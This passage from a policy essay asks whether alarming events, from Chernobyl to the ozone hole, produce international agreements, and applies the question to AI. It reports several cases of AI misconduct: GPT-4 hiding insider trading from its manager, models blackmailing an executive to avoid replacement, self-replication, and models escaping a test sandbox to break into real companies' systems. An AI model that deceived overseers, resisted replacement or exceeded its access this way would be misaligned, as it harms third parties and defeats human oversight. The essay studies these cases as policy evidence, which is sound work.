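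Neither government had to give up anything for the hotline. The Soviet Union also concluded from the Cuban Missile Crisis that it had been outgunned, and it went from a few dozen long-range missiles in 1962 to more than a thousand by the end of the decade.

### Three reactor accidents

Nuclear power offers something closer to a controlled comparison, because three famous accidents involved the same industry and the same international agency.

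A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Twelve days earlier, *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a covered-up reactor accident, had opened in American cinemas. About 140,000 people left their homes, although AI Impacts describes the physical harm as too small to measure. Foreign governments asked for the American reports and some sent observers, but none pressed for a treaty. The accident had exposed bad training and weak regulation in the United States, which the country could fix by itself.

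The Three Mile Island accident still led to useful institutions and guidelines. American power companies set up an institute whose inspectors compared plants and embarrassed the operators of bad ones, and operators around the world copied it after Chernobyl. The IAEA started sending review teams to countries that invited them. By early 1985 it had also published guidelines on how governments should report accidents and help each other, but its members weren't yet willing to make them binding.

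The Chernobyl accident changed governments' minds about binding rules for nuclear accidents. The Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not announce it until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation two days later. By 26 September governments had adopted two conventions. One required them to notify other countries of an accident whose effects might cross a border, and the other set out how to request and provide help. The negotiators could work from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had already written.

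Unlike a staged demonstration, the fallout did not require governments to trust anyone else's account, Soviet or American, because each could measure the radiation on its own soil. Each also knew that its neighbours were doing the same, so the accident's scale became common knowledge despite an attempt to hide it.

Wilkinson and colleagues cite Chernobyl as a case in which disaster forced cooperation that Cold War tension had blocked, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) offers the assistance convention as a model for AI. Both conventions were worth having, but neither limited any country's nuclear power programme, set reactor safety standards or provided for plant inspections. They therefore resemble the AI incident channel announced in 2026 more than the 1987 missile treaty.

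At Fukushima in March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power needed to cool three reactors, and people around the world watched the reactor buildings explode on television. The accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. Six months after the accident, the IAEA's members endorsed a nonbinding action plan. Switzerland then proposed a binding amendment that would have pushed countries to upgrade old reactors. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 governments settled for a declaration.

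By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the notification and assistance conventions had already closed the most obvious gaps, and most of the contamination outside Japan drifted over the Pacific. Japan responded by shutting down all its reactors for a time, and Germany decided to close its own for good, but countries that can protect themselves alone have less reason to negotiate.

### The ozone hole

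The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best precedent for people who hope that a visible danger will bring governments together. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Twenty-eight months later governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs. They later strengthened the agreement into a near-total phase-out, and every country has now joined it.

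Governments signed the Vienna Convention, which set up the framework for the Montreal Protocol, in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole. The convention therefore can't have resulted from the discovery, although AI Impacts lists both agreements as results of it. Chemists had warned about CFCs in 1974, the United States had banned most aerosols that used them in 1978, and the UN's environment programme had spent years preparing for an agreement.

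*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies and economic arrangements that made it attractive to poorer countries. That is broadly right, though the consensus was limited. Scientists agreed that CFCs could destroy ozone, but hadn't yet proved that CFCs had caused the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later recalled that the negotiators set the hole aside for that reason. The hole must have made the public and politicians more anxious, but how much it changed the treaty is uncertain.

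Industry's shift is easier to trace. The chemical company DuPont, which had fought regulation for years, came to expect profits from substitutes and backed international limits in 1986. George Shultz supported a strong treaty inside an administration that generally disliked regulation. American officials also estimated that the benefits of preventing skin cancers would far exceed the cost of cutting CFCs, even if the United States acted alone. A country that benefits from acting alone isn't in a prisoner's dilemma and has little need for assurance that its rivals will act too.

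Preparation helped again later with hydrofluorocarbons, the gases that replaced CFCs and turned out to warm the climate. According to a Chatham House article, the United States had a complete draft amendment on these gases years before governments were politically able to adopt it.

### Three streams and five conditions

The political scientist John Kingdon developed a model in the 1980s that fits the ozone story rather well. He thought of policy as three streams that mostly flow separately:

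- **Problems:** a shocking event or statistic makes people pay attention to something.
- **Policies:** experts develop proposals, often for years before anyone wants them.
- **Politics:** elections, public moods and interest groups make leaders more or less willing to act.

Major change becomes possible when the three streams meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so someone has to be ready to connect the problem to a proposal before the window closes. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs, and Shultz was one on ozone. A warning shot mainly affects the problem stream. If nobody has a workable proposal, or the people in power don't want it, the window closes with nothing done.

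Kingdon based his model on how the American government sets its agenda. A treaty between rivals needs policy windows to be open in at least two governments at once, and a shock that opens one can close the other. In 1946 American officials wanted some version of their proposal, while Stalin wanted an atomic bomb.

An essay on AI warning shots and international agreements builds on Kingdon and proposes five conditions that should hold when a shock arrives. A respected institution should already exist, the cause of the harm should be clear, the harm should cross borders, the important governments' interests should align, and somebody should have a solution ready. The essay draws these conditions from Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, and offers them as a rough guide, not as a way to make predictions.

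The entries below apply the five conditions to the eight events. Several are debatable.

| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Harm abroad | Shared interest | Ready solution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikini | Yes | Yes | No | No | One side's only | Nothing |
| Castle Bravo | Weak | Yes | Yes | Not until 1963 | Not until 1962 | Partial ban after 9 years |
| Sputnik | No | Yes | No | No | No | A race |
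| Cuba | No | Yes | Threatened | Yes | Yes | Hotline |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No treaty |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not yet proven | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding cuts |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes | Non-binding plan |

Having a clear cause does little to distinguish the successes from the failures. Sputnik is among the failures even though everyone knew who had launched it, and the most successful treaty on the list came before scientists had explained the event that publicised it. An existing institution seems to speed up agreement, as it did after Chernobyl. But three of the events that produced no binding agreement also had an institution in place, and Kennedy and Khrushchev set up their hotline without one.

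Harm across borders better explains which events led to treaties. Nobody outside the United States was hurt at Three Mile Island, and nobody outside Japan suffered much from Fukushima. The Cuban Missile Crisis suggests widening the condition to shared danger, since governments responded mostly to the risk of a war that never happened. Having a solution ready also mattered, provided that both sides could accept it. The Baruch Plan was detailed and well prepared, but the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American nuclear monopoly.

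Shared interest fits every case, but this is weak evidence for the condition because people usually judge whether governments' interests were aligned by whether they reached an agreement. Judged that way, the condition can't fail. Testing it requires evidence from before the event, such as Stalin's crash programme or DuPont's research on substitutes. Even then, interests can change. An observer who saw Moscow reject the partial test ban in 1962 might reasonably have coded the superpowers as opposed, but the Cuban missile crisis then changed what they wanted. If shocks can create the shared interest they are supposed to require, someone using the list in advance could wrongly rule out a real chance of agreement.

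COVID-19, the essay's remaining case, hurt every country, and the World Health Organization already existed to respond to it, but governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. They negotiated for more than three years to produce the 2025 pandemic agreement, which is binding but has no means of enforcement and doesn't include the United States. That outcome is consistent with the five conditions.

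Wilkinson and colleagues use different cases: the financial crisis of 2007–08, COVID-19 and the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked computers around the world. They think the outcome depends on whether people see the event as a common crisis, whether somebody has recognised authority to act, whether channels for coordination already exist, and whether the main actors' incentives are aligned. The last two overlap with the five conditions. The first is a useful addition, because the same event can look like one company's mistake or a danger to everyone, depending on who explains it first.

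Neither list adequately covers whether an event turns people against a technology or makes them keener on it. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a LessWrong post, proposes that a useful warning has to be unexpected, be blamed on AI, and turn people against further development. Sputnik met the first requirement but not the last. The post adds that people only have to believe AI is to blame, even if it isn't. AI Impacts describes a similar case in Europe, where opposition to genetically modified crops rose sharply after mad cow disease, which had nothing to do with genetic modification. Campaigners therefore have reason to expect surprises, and everyone else has reason to worry about what governments might ban after a badly understood AI accident.

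### How far eight cases can go

Eight events are too few to show which of the five yes-or-no conditions matter, or whether some matter only together, because the conditions can combine in 32 ways. The events also aren't independent. The conventions adopted after Chernobyl grew out of work done after Three Mile Island, Fukushima led to less new international action partly because those conventions already existed, and the test ban followed both Castle Bravo and the Cuban Missile Crisis.

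The essay's choice of cases also favors famous events. It covers well-documented events that AI researchers often mention and that ended in different ways. This is better than covering only successes, but it leaves out shocks that governments ignored and people forgot. It also leaves out treaties that needed no shock. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, banned military bases across a continent and granted rights of inspection, though no disaster had happened there. Some agreements that followed a disaster might have been reached without one.

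How much governments had to give up seems at least as informative as any of the five conditions. The hotline and the Chernobyl conventions took months to agree, and they covered communication, accident reporting and assistance. The test ban took nine years and still let the superpowers keep developing warheads. The Montreal Protocol is the only agreement here that made countries stop producing something valuable within a few years of a shock, and by then the largest manufacturer expected to profit from the replacement.

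## Staged demonstrations and films about AI danger

Events like the ozone hole or a reactor accident can't be scheduled, so people who want an AI agreement before a disaster have tried to demonstrate the danger deliberately, through laboratory tests and, in 2026, a documentary film.

### A trading bot at Bletchley Park

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Members of a government taskforce presented a test by Apollo Research, a London group that checks AI models for deception. Apollo had put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in charge of trading shares for an invented company that badly needed profits. A simulated colleague tipped it off about an unannounced merger. The model had been warned that trading on such tips was illegal, but it often bought the shares anyway and hid the real reason from its manager. In Apollo's written account, it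 traded on the tip in about three-quarters of runs.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told the BBC he found it slightly soothing that his team had to look around a little for a scenario that produced this behaviour.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks at the summit. The display can't have contributed much to that, because diplomats had negotiated the text beforehand. Nobody seems to have surveyed the delegates before and after the display, so we don't know whether it changed any minds.

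A display like this can create common knowledge among the people in the room, whereas separate briefings in Washington and Beijing would have created only shared knowledge. After a public showing, each government at least knows that the other could have seen it, but not whether the other's leaders took it seriously.

Closed briefings let presenters show results that would be dangerous to publish. They also let officials admit that they are alarmed without a rival hearing it, but coordination requires the rival to know that they are alarmed.

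### The blackmail tests

Anthropic's blackmail tests reached far more people. The company first described the blackmail in May 2025, in its safety report on Claude Opus 4, and the BBC and many other outlets covered it within days. The American television programme *60 Minutes* covered the tests that November.

In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger version with 16 models from several developers. As in the set-up Harris described, a model about to be replaced finds a damaging secret in an invented company's emails. Nobody told the model to use blackmail. Claude Opus 4 used it in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Harris's range of 79% to 96% is right for the models that used blackmail most often, but others used it much less. OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in 9% and 12% of runs, and only after Anthropic had adapted the scenario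 for them.

The DeepSeek result may be the most useful for coordination, because neither government can use it to blame only the other side's AI. Chinese officials might distrust an American competitor's finding about a Chinese model, but Anthropic released its code, so a Chinese laboratory could run the test itself. Chinese researchers also stage their own tests. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models, one American and one Chinese, could make working copies of themselves when told to.

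Critics object that Anthropic set the models up to misbehave, and Anthropic conceded much of this. It had deliberately left the models few options besides failing at their goal or doing harm, and had put the incriminating facts unusually close together. It also said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute made a broader complaint in 2025, comparing research on AI "scheming" to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which scientists read too much into striking anecdotes. They wanted better controls and more caution about attributing human motives to models.

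Defenders reply that stress tests are supposed to be extreme, and that car makers crash cars into walls without claiming that such crashes are typical. This is a good answer to the charge that the tests are worthless, but it also means that 96% isn't an estimate of how often an AI assistant would blackmail its employer. Such an estimate would require knowing how often a real assistant learns that it is about to be shut down, has access to a damaging secret and sees no better way out.

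One of Anthropic's results makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably being tested. If the model had been playing along with an obvious exercise, one would expect the opposite pattern. The result isn't conclusive, because what a model writes may not reveal what drives its behaviour.

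American legislators heard about the tests in June 2025, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified to a House committee on competition with China. He said that if a system occasionally tries to blackmail people, nobody would want it to design its own successor, and that a country that neglected safety would lose the race. This was an argument for racing more carefully rather than for stopping, and a Chinese official following the hearing would have learned that Anthropic still thought there was a race to win.

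### *The AI Doc*

The blackmail story also appears in *The AI Doc*, which opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. One of its directors, Daniel Roher, was about to become a father and wanted to know what sort of world his son would live in. Silverstein (2026), who covered the premiere for the Sundance film festival's website in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, writes that the team spoke to about 140 people before Roher interviewed more than 40. The interviewees included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg declined.

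The film alternates between people who expect catastrophe and people who think there has never been a better time to have a child. Roher and his co-director, Charlie Tyrell, don't settle the argument. The interviewer in POV Magazine's *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis* sees the film as pragmatic because it presents AI as already here and in need of ethical rules. Audiences therefore learn together that AI may be very dangerous and that the experts disagree. Americans had a similar experience with nuclear war in 1983, when Sagan and Kissinger argued on television after *The Day After*.

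The Center for Humane Technology promoted the film as one "to be experienced together" that could create "shared clarity", and urged people to take their friends and family. It also invited them to join a campaign called the Human Movement. The invitation roughly follows Fiske's advice to pair a frightening message with something people can do, although she added that people have to expect the action to work.

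Few people saw *The AI Doc* (2026) in cinemas. The Numbers, a box-office database, records takings of $646,020 from 786 cinemas on the opening weekend and $1,271,825 after two weeks. At a guess of $12 a ticket, the two-week total is about 106,000 tickets, while at least 750 times as many people watched *The Day After* in a single evening. The opening weekend averaged only about 70 tickets per cinema, so it must have been clear to many viewers that the country wasn't watching with them.

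The home release on 14 April will have added viewers, but they watched on different days. SLUG Magazine's *The AI Doc* (2026), an events listing, was still advertising a screening in Utah at the end of August. Audiences at such screenings, like those at the old meetings that showed *The War Game*, don't learn what the rest of the country has seen.

*The AI Doc* (2026) has Rotten Tomatoes scores of 90% from critics and 87% from audiences, according to a listings page. But people who pay to see a documentary about AI are unlikely to be typical, and they can enjoy it without changing their minds. Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after survey of its audience like those researchers carried out in 1983.

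The Numbers lists limited releases of the film in New Zealand and Uruguay on the same day as the American release, and in Australia in May. There is no sign of a showing in China, where audiences would probably be less worried about AI. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69% of people in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. An American president who saw those figures might doubt that Chinese leaders were under any pressure to hold back. He could be wrong, because the survey didn't measure what Chinese officials think, and people who expect AI to do more good than harm can still want a treaty against the worst outcomes.

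### What warnings do to readers

The closest thing to a controlled test of such material is a survey experiment from the first half of 2026. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for their views on AI before and after giving them several pages to read. Most people read neutral explanations of AI, which either used humanlike terms or avoided them. But 97 of the 815 people in the final sample read warnings of catastrophe, including a claim that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

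The warnings substantially changed what people thought about AI, whereas humanlike wording made little or no difference. The blackmail story is often criticised for such wording. Silverstein summarises the version in *The AI Doc* as an AI learning to blackmail a chief executive "because it feared it would be replaced". In its experiment, Anthropic gave the models the incriminating emails and did not measure fear. The simplified version is misleading, but Hou and colleagues' result suggests that the word "feared" changes people's views less than critics of such language assume.

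The effect of the warnings need not contradict the 1983 surveys, in which *The Day After* hardly changed opinions on policy. Hou and colleagues asked about other things, such as whether humans might lose control of AI and whether safety testing works. Viewers of *The Day After* did change their minds about the facts of nuclear war, including their own chances of surviving one. Most Americans in 1983 had also held views on nuclear weapons for decades, while views on AI today are probably less settled.

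Hou and colleagues paid their participants and checked that they had understood each article, unlike film-makers with their audiences. They questioned participants again straight after reading, and the effect might have faded within weeks, as much of the attention to nuclear war did after the 1983 broadcast. The alarming texts were arguments about the future, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to news of an actual AI failure. Hou and colleagues also didn't ask participants what they thought other readers believed, which matters most for common knowledge.

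### Sceptics who imagined a disaster

More argument doesn't necessarily bring people closer to agreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project in the spring of 2023 involving 22 people who disagreed about AI. Half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records at predicting world events, and half were experts who were worried about AI. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried expert put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, even though the sceptics had typically spent 80 hours on the project and the experts 31, and both groups could summarise the other's arguments well.

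Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what the participants would think if certain things happened by 2030. They asked some questions twice, once for a quick answer of about ten minutes and once for an answer that took at least an hour. These are the median estimates of catastrophe by 2100 if the event happened:

| Event by 2030 | Time spent | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 10 minutes | 0.25% | 32% |
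| AI causes two disasters, the second killing at least 100,000 or doing $10 billion of damage | 10 minutes | 0.32% | 37% |
| The same two disasters | An hour | 1.3% | 17% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 10 minutes | 0.25% | 20% |
| The same finding | An hour | 1% | 25% |
| Four peer-reviewed examples of AI pursuing goals such as self-preservation | 10 minutes | 0.15% | 21% |

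The sceptics' rise from 0.10% to 0.25% was for the single disaster in the first row, although one account that circulates online attributes it to a series of disasters that killed 100,000 people. After thinking for an hour about two disasters, the median sceptic went to 1.3%, thirteen times the original estimate but still much lower than the worried experts' figures.

Some of this caution follows from arithmetic. People who put the risk at 0.10% can't also expect a good chance of later raising it above 1%, because their current estimate would then have to be higher. But this doesn't explain the answer about two disasters. The median sceptic gave those a 0.25% chance, so they could consistently have raised their estimate to as much as 40% afterwards (0.10% divided by 0.25%). The sceptics stopped at 1.3% because they still thought that killing everybody would be very hard.

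After ten minutes, the worried experts thought two disasters would make catastrophe more likely, but after an hour their median forecast fell to 17%, below where it had started. Perhaps they thought the survivors would act on AI, which would support the hope that a warning shot could help. However, one expert answered 90% and another 6%, and Rosenberg and colleagues doubt how robust such forecasts are.

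The last row of the table, which comes closest to the blackmail tests, is discouraging for people who stage such tests. Two years before Anthropic published the results of those tests, both groups expected such examples to change their estimates very little or not at all. One worried participant explained that such examples are "not very difficult to demonstrate". The sceptics wanted to see real capabilities, and were more impressed by the idea of an AI that could survive on its own outside the laboratory.

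A leader doesn't need to expect extinction to want a treaty, though. The expected loss from racing, D, would rise sharply if AI had just killed 100,000 people, even if nobody thought it could kill everyone. One sceptic in the study saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, calling both "too damn high". The study doesn't show whether sceptics would support restraint after a disaster, because its questions were mainly about something else.

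It does suggest that a demonstration has to convince its audience's peers first. For each group, the most informative event was a change of mind among people like themselves. The median sceptic would put the risk of extinction at 1% if superforecasters in general came to put it at 5% or more, but wouldn't move at all if well-known AI safety researchers halved their estimates. If officials are similar, a Chinese minister will pay more attention to alarm among Chinese scientists than to an American film, and the reverse is probably true of an American official.

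These forecasts are also more than three years old, and superforecasters have underestimated AI before. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters in an earlier tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while specialists gave 24.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran both projects, published another study in August 2024 on which events would be most informative about AI risk. But only four to six experts forecast each event, and the study's warning shot was an AI gaining administrative power, whether or not it caused deaths or damage. Nobody seems to have gone back to the original 22 participants since the blackmail tests.

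### When nothing bad happens

A harmless demonstration can also reassure people. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, a 2024 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible has happened, so people can see the same event as a narrow escape or as proof that the danger was exaggerated.

Gwern's main example is Sydney, the personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023, when it threatened some of its users. Sydney couldn't carry out any of its threats, so people made jokes and songs about them and got used to them. Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to patch. Gwern compares people's amusement to laughing when a small child threatens to kill you, which is reasonable only because nearly all children grow up to be decent adults, and nobody has that assurance about AI.

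Gwern also expected that if researchers had to work hard to bring out a personality like Sydney in later models, everyone would say the researchers had induced it. People raised the same objection to the blackmail tests less than a year later.

The essay goes too far in concluding that there will be no warning shots. Kennedy and Khrushchev had a near miss in 1962, and they set up a hotline eight months later rather than taking the outcome as evidence that they were safe. But they had no doubt about what nuclear weapons would do if fired. People disagree about what AI could do, so they can watch the same near miss and disagree about what almost happened.

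Two officials can reason correctly from the same demonstration and end up disagreeing more than before. Suppose both watch a model fail a blackmail test, and both think a dangerous model is twice as likely as a safe one to fail it. An official who began with a 25% chance that the model was dangerous should now say 40%, while one who began at 1% should say about 2%. A third official who believes that clever testers could get blackmail out of any model, safe or dangerous, shouldn't change his mind at all.

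*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI research agenda by researchers who want an international halt, lists how to "create common understanding about AI risks" among about 400 questions that still need work.

Asking people before a test what result would change their minds might help, as Rosenberg and colleagues did with their forecasters. American and Chinese officials could agree on a test, tell each other what they would do if the models failed, and then run it on models from both countries. Either side would then find it harder to call a failure a trick. They would still have to agree on what counted as failing, which even the forecasters had trouble doing. One of them complained that the answer to the question about self-preservation depended so heavily on who was judging that his forecast was "essentially meaningless".

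## Real AI failures and what governments did next

In July 2026, a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack turned into a real accident. The models escaped a computing environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Two months later, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Both governments had begun working toward these steps before the accident, although the sequence looks like the one Harris and Raskin were hoping for.

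### Two disclosures

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was a more capable research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had set them a hacking test and weakened their usual tendency to refuse such work, but nobody had told them to leave the test environment or attack another company. According to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, the models were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, called the incident a "warning shot".

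OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of 141,006 test runs a Claude model got into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The earliest incident was in April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

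The two companies described different failures. OpenAI's models had forced their way out. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected, so they mostly mistook real computers for part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is partly fair, but one model, Claude Opus 4.7, kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. A second model suspected that its target was real but convinced itself otherwise, and only the newest model stopped.

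The Center for AI Safety told its readers that Anthropic's models had "escaped too", although Anthropic says none of them deliberately tried to. People who followed the same two disclosures could conclude either that AI is becoming hard to contain or that some engineers had left access open. Chwe raised this difficulty about public events, since an audience also has to know how everyone else understood what they saw.

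As demonstrations, the July incidents had a big advantage over the blackmail tests because nobody had to take the developer's word that something had happened. Hugging Face, a separate company, reported the attack before OpenAI did, much as Swedish technicians detected radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow announced the accident. A sceptic could still object that OpenAI had asked its models to hack and they had done so. The damage was also too small for most people to have felt it.

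The best-documented effect was on the rival company. Anthropic looked for similar incidents because OpenAI had admitted to its own, found three break-ins that it could probably have kept quiet about, and published them within ten days. Scrutiny can also make people less open. The politicians in Gottlieb's experiment in Mali responded to it by holding fewer public meetings. Disclosing second may have been easier for Anthropic, which took care to list the ways in which its cases were milder.

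### Pacing the Frontier

Sam Altman said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the attack forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and that Altman later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

On 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day it had 1,224 signatures, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* called it the most important open letter in years. By early August it had 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

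The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they didn't ask for the slowdown itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They argued that no company or country can easily hold back alone, because its competitors would race ahead, and that any slowdown would need a way to check that everyone was taking part. The problem they described is close to the stag hunt, with the added need for verification.

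An open letter is also a good way to create common knowledge among colleagues. A researcher at OpenAI who privately wanted to slow down could now see how many others did too, and they could see her name on it. But the companies Nolan names are all American-owned, so the letter gave Chinese developers some evidence of what their American counterparts wanted without giving the Americans any about Chinese developers.

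The letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but the signatories' main fear was that companies would soon automate AI research, with each generation of AI building the next faster than people could supervise. They could have made the same argument in June. The incident probably made the letter easier to sign, and perhaps easier for two companies to endorse, but organisers may well have begun collecting the more than a thousand signatures before 21 July.

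Members of Congress also introduced bills that summer. The Frontier Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the government suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Internal use was relevant to the July incidents, since one of the models involved had been used only inside OpenAI. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut their models down. Each bill had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. If Congress passed them, the bills would bind companies under American law but not China.

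### The opposite lesson

Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that after an AI accident some people would call for better AI to defend against the next one. One such call came immediately, at the end of OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the company that was attacked, said the incident proved that safety would come from "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His staff had already been using their own open-source models to reconstruct the attack.

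Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared a letter in which more than 50 companies argued that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, help American business and American leadership. Many American companies use Chinese open-weight models, and the Center for AI Safety thinks the letter was a response to reports that the White House was considering a ban on them, rather than to the accident. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that concentrating power in the name of safety seemed dangerous in itself.

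Meanwhile, the US government was treating Chinese AI as the threat. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. The government banned imports of humanoid robots, and China threatened to retaliate.

Anthropic shows that these attitudes can coexist. Within about a week it endorsed the pacing letter, published its own incidents and, in a statement on open-weight models that Willison quotes, warned that authoritarian governments could end up with stronger AI than America's. It also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. A Chinese official reading all three documents would have learned that Anthropic was worried about both AI and China. In the earlier models, the first worry raises D, the shared loss from racing, while the second raises the loss from showing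 restraint if the rival doesn't reciprocate.

### A post with 100 million views

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had been saying much the same since 2023.

| Warning | Date | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|
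| Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. His warning stayed famous for years, but it didn't set off a reaction like the one to Coxon's post. Within about two days of the post, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister wanted a multinational treaty on superintelligence.

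The number of views is similar to the number of Americans who watched *The Day After*, but one person can account for many views, and some views last only a second. X shows the count beneath each post, so readers could see roughly how many times others had looked at it, while viewers in 1983 had to infer the size of the audience from the publicity. The visible count helps create common knowledge among people who use X, though China blocks the site.

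Coxon also had support that Sharma apparently lacked. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Outsiders find it harder to attribute a warning to a personal grievance when current employees back the colleague who has just left.

### Availability cascades

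Lichtenberg offers a less flattering explanation. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, so that others hear it more often too. This can happen whether the claim is true or false. On this account, the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more right than Hinton.

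A related phenomenon, the information cascade, can happen even if everyone reasons well. Suppose people decide one after another whether to say that AI is a grave danger, and each has a private hunch that is right two times in three. The first two both think it is, and say so. The third has the opposite hunch, but two hunches outweigh one, so she agrees with them. Everyone after her reasons the same way and agrees too, whatever their own hunch. Even if a hundred people end up saying the same thing, their agreement contains no more evidence than the first two hunches did, so there is still a one in five chance that they are all wrong.

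Small accidents, such as which accounts share a post in its first hour, can decide which way a cascade goes. That could explain why Coxon's post spread widely and Sharma's didn't. Silence can also cascade, with each person saying nothing because the others seem unconcerned. This is roughly what Harris meant by an "invisible consensus".

Harris would therefore say that in September, people who were already worried learned that others were too. The cascade theorists would say that many of them became worried, or began saying they were, because others did. The difference matters for a treaty. Agreement that rests on a couple of early hunches, as in a cascade, can collapse when better evidence turns up or the next post expresses the opposite view, so a foreign government would be unwise to count on it.

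Some evidence supports Harris's version. In a survey published in June, before the July disclosures and the resignation, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly. Hubinger and Benton also knew Anthropic from the inside, so they didn't need to copy anyone. But thinking AI is moving too fast is very different from expecting it to kill everyone, and no pollster seems to have asked people before September how many others they thought agreed with them. Without that data, the two explanations are hard to tell apart, and both may be partly right.

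### Anger over data centres

By September, many Americans had a more ordinary reason to dislike AI companies, which were building enormous data centres. People living nearby worried about noise, water and electricity bills. Lichtenberg cites three polling and research groups that each found opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026. By the time Coxon resigned, 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried about higher electricity rates. Two other polls found that at least 71% opposed having a data centre in their area, more than opposed having a nuclear plant there.

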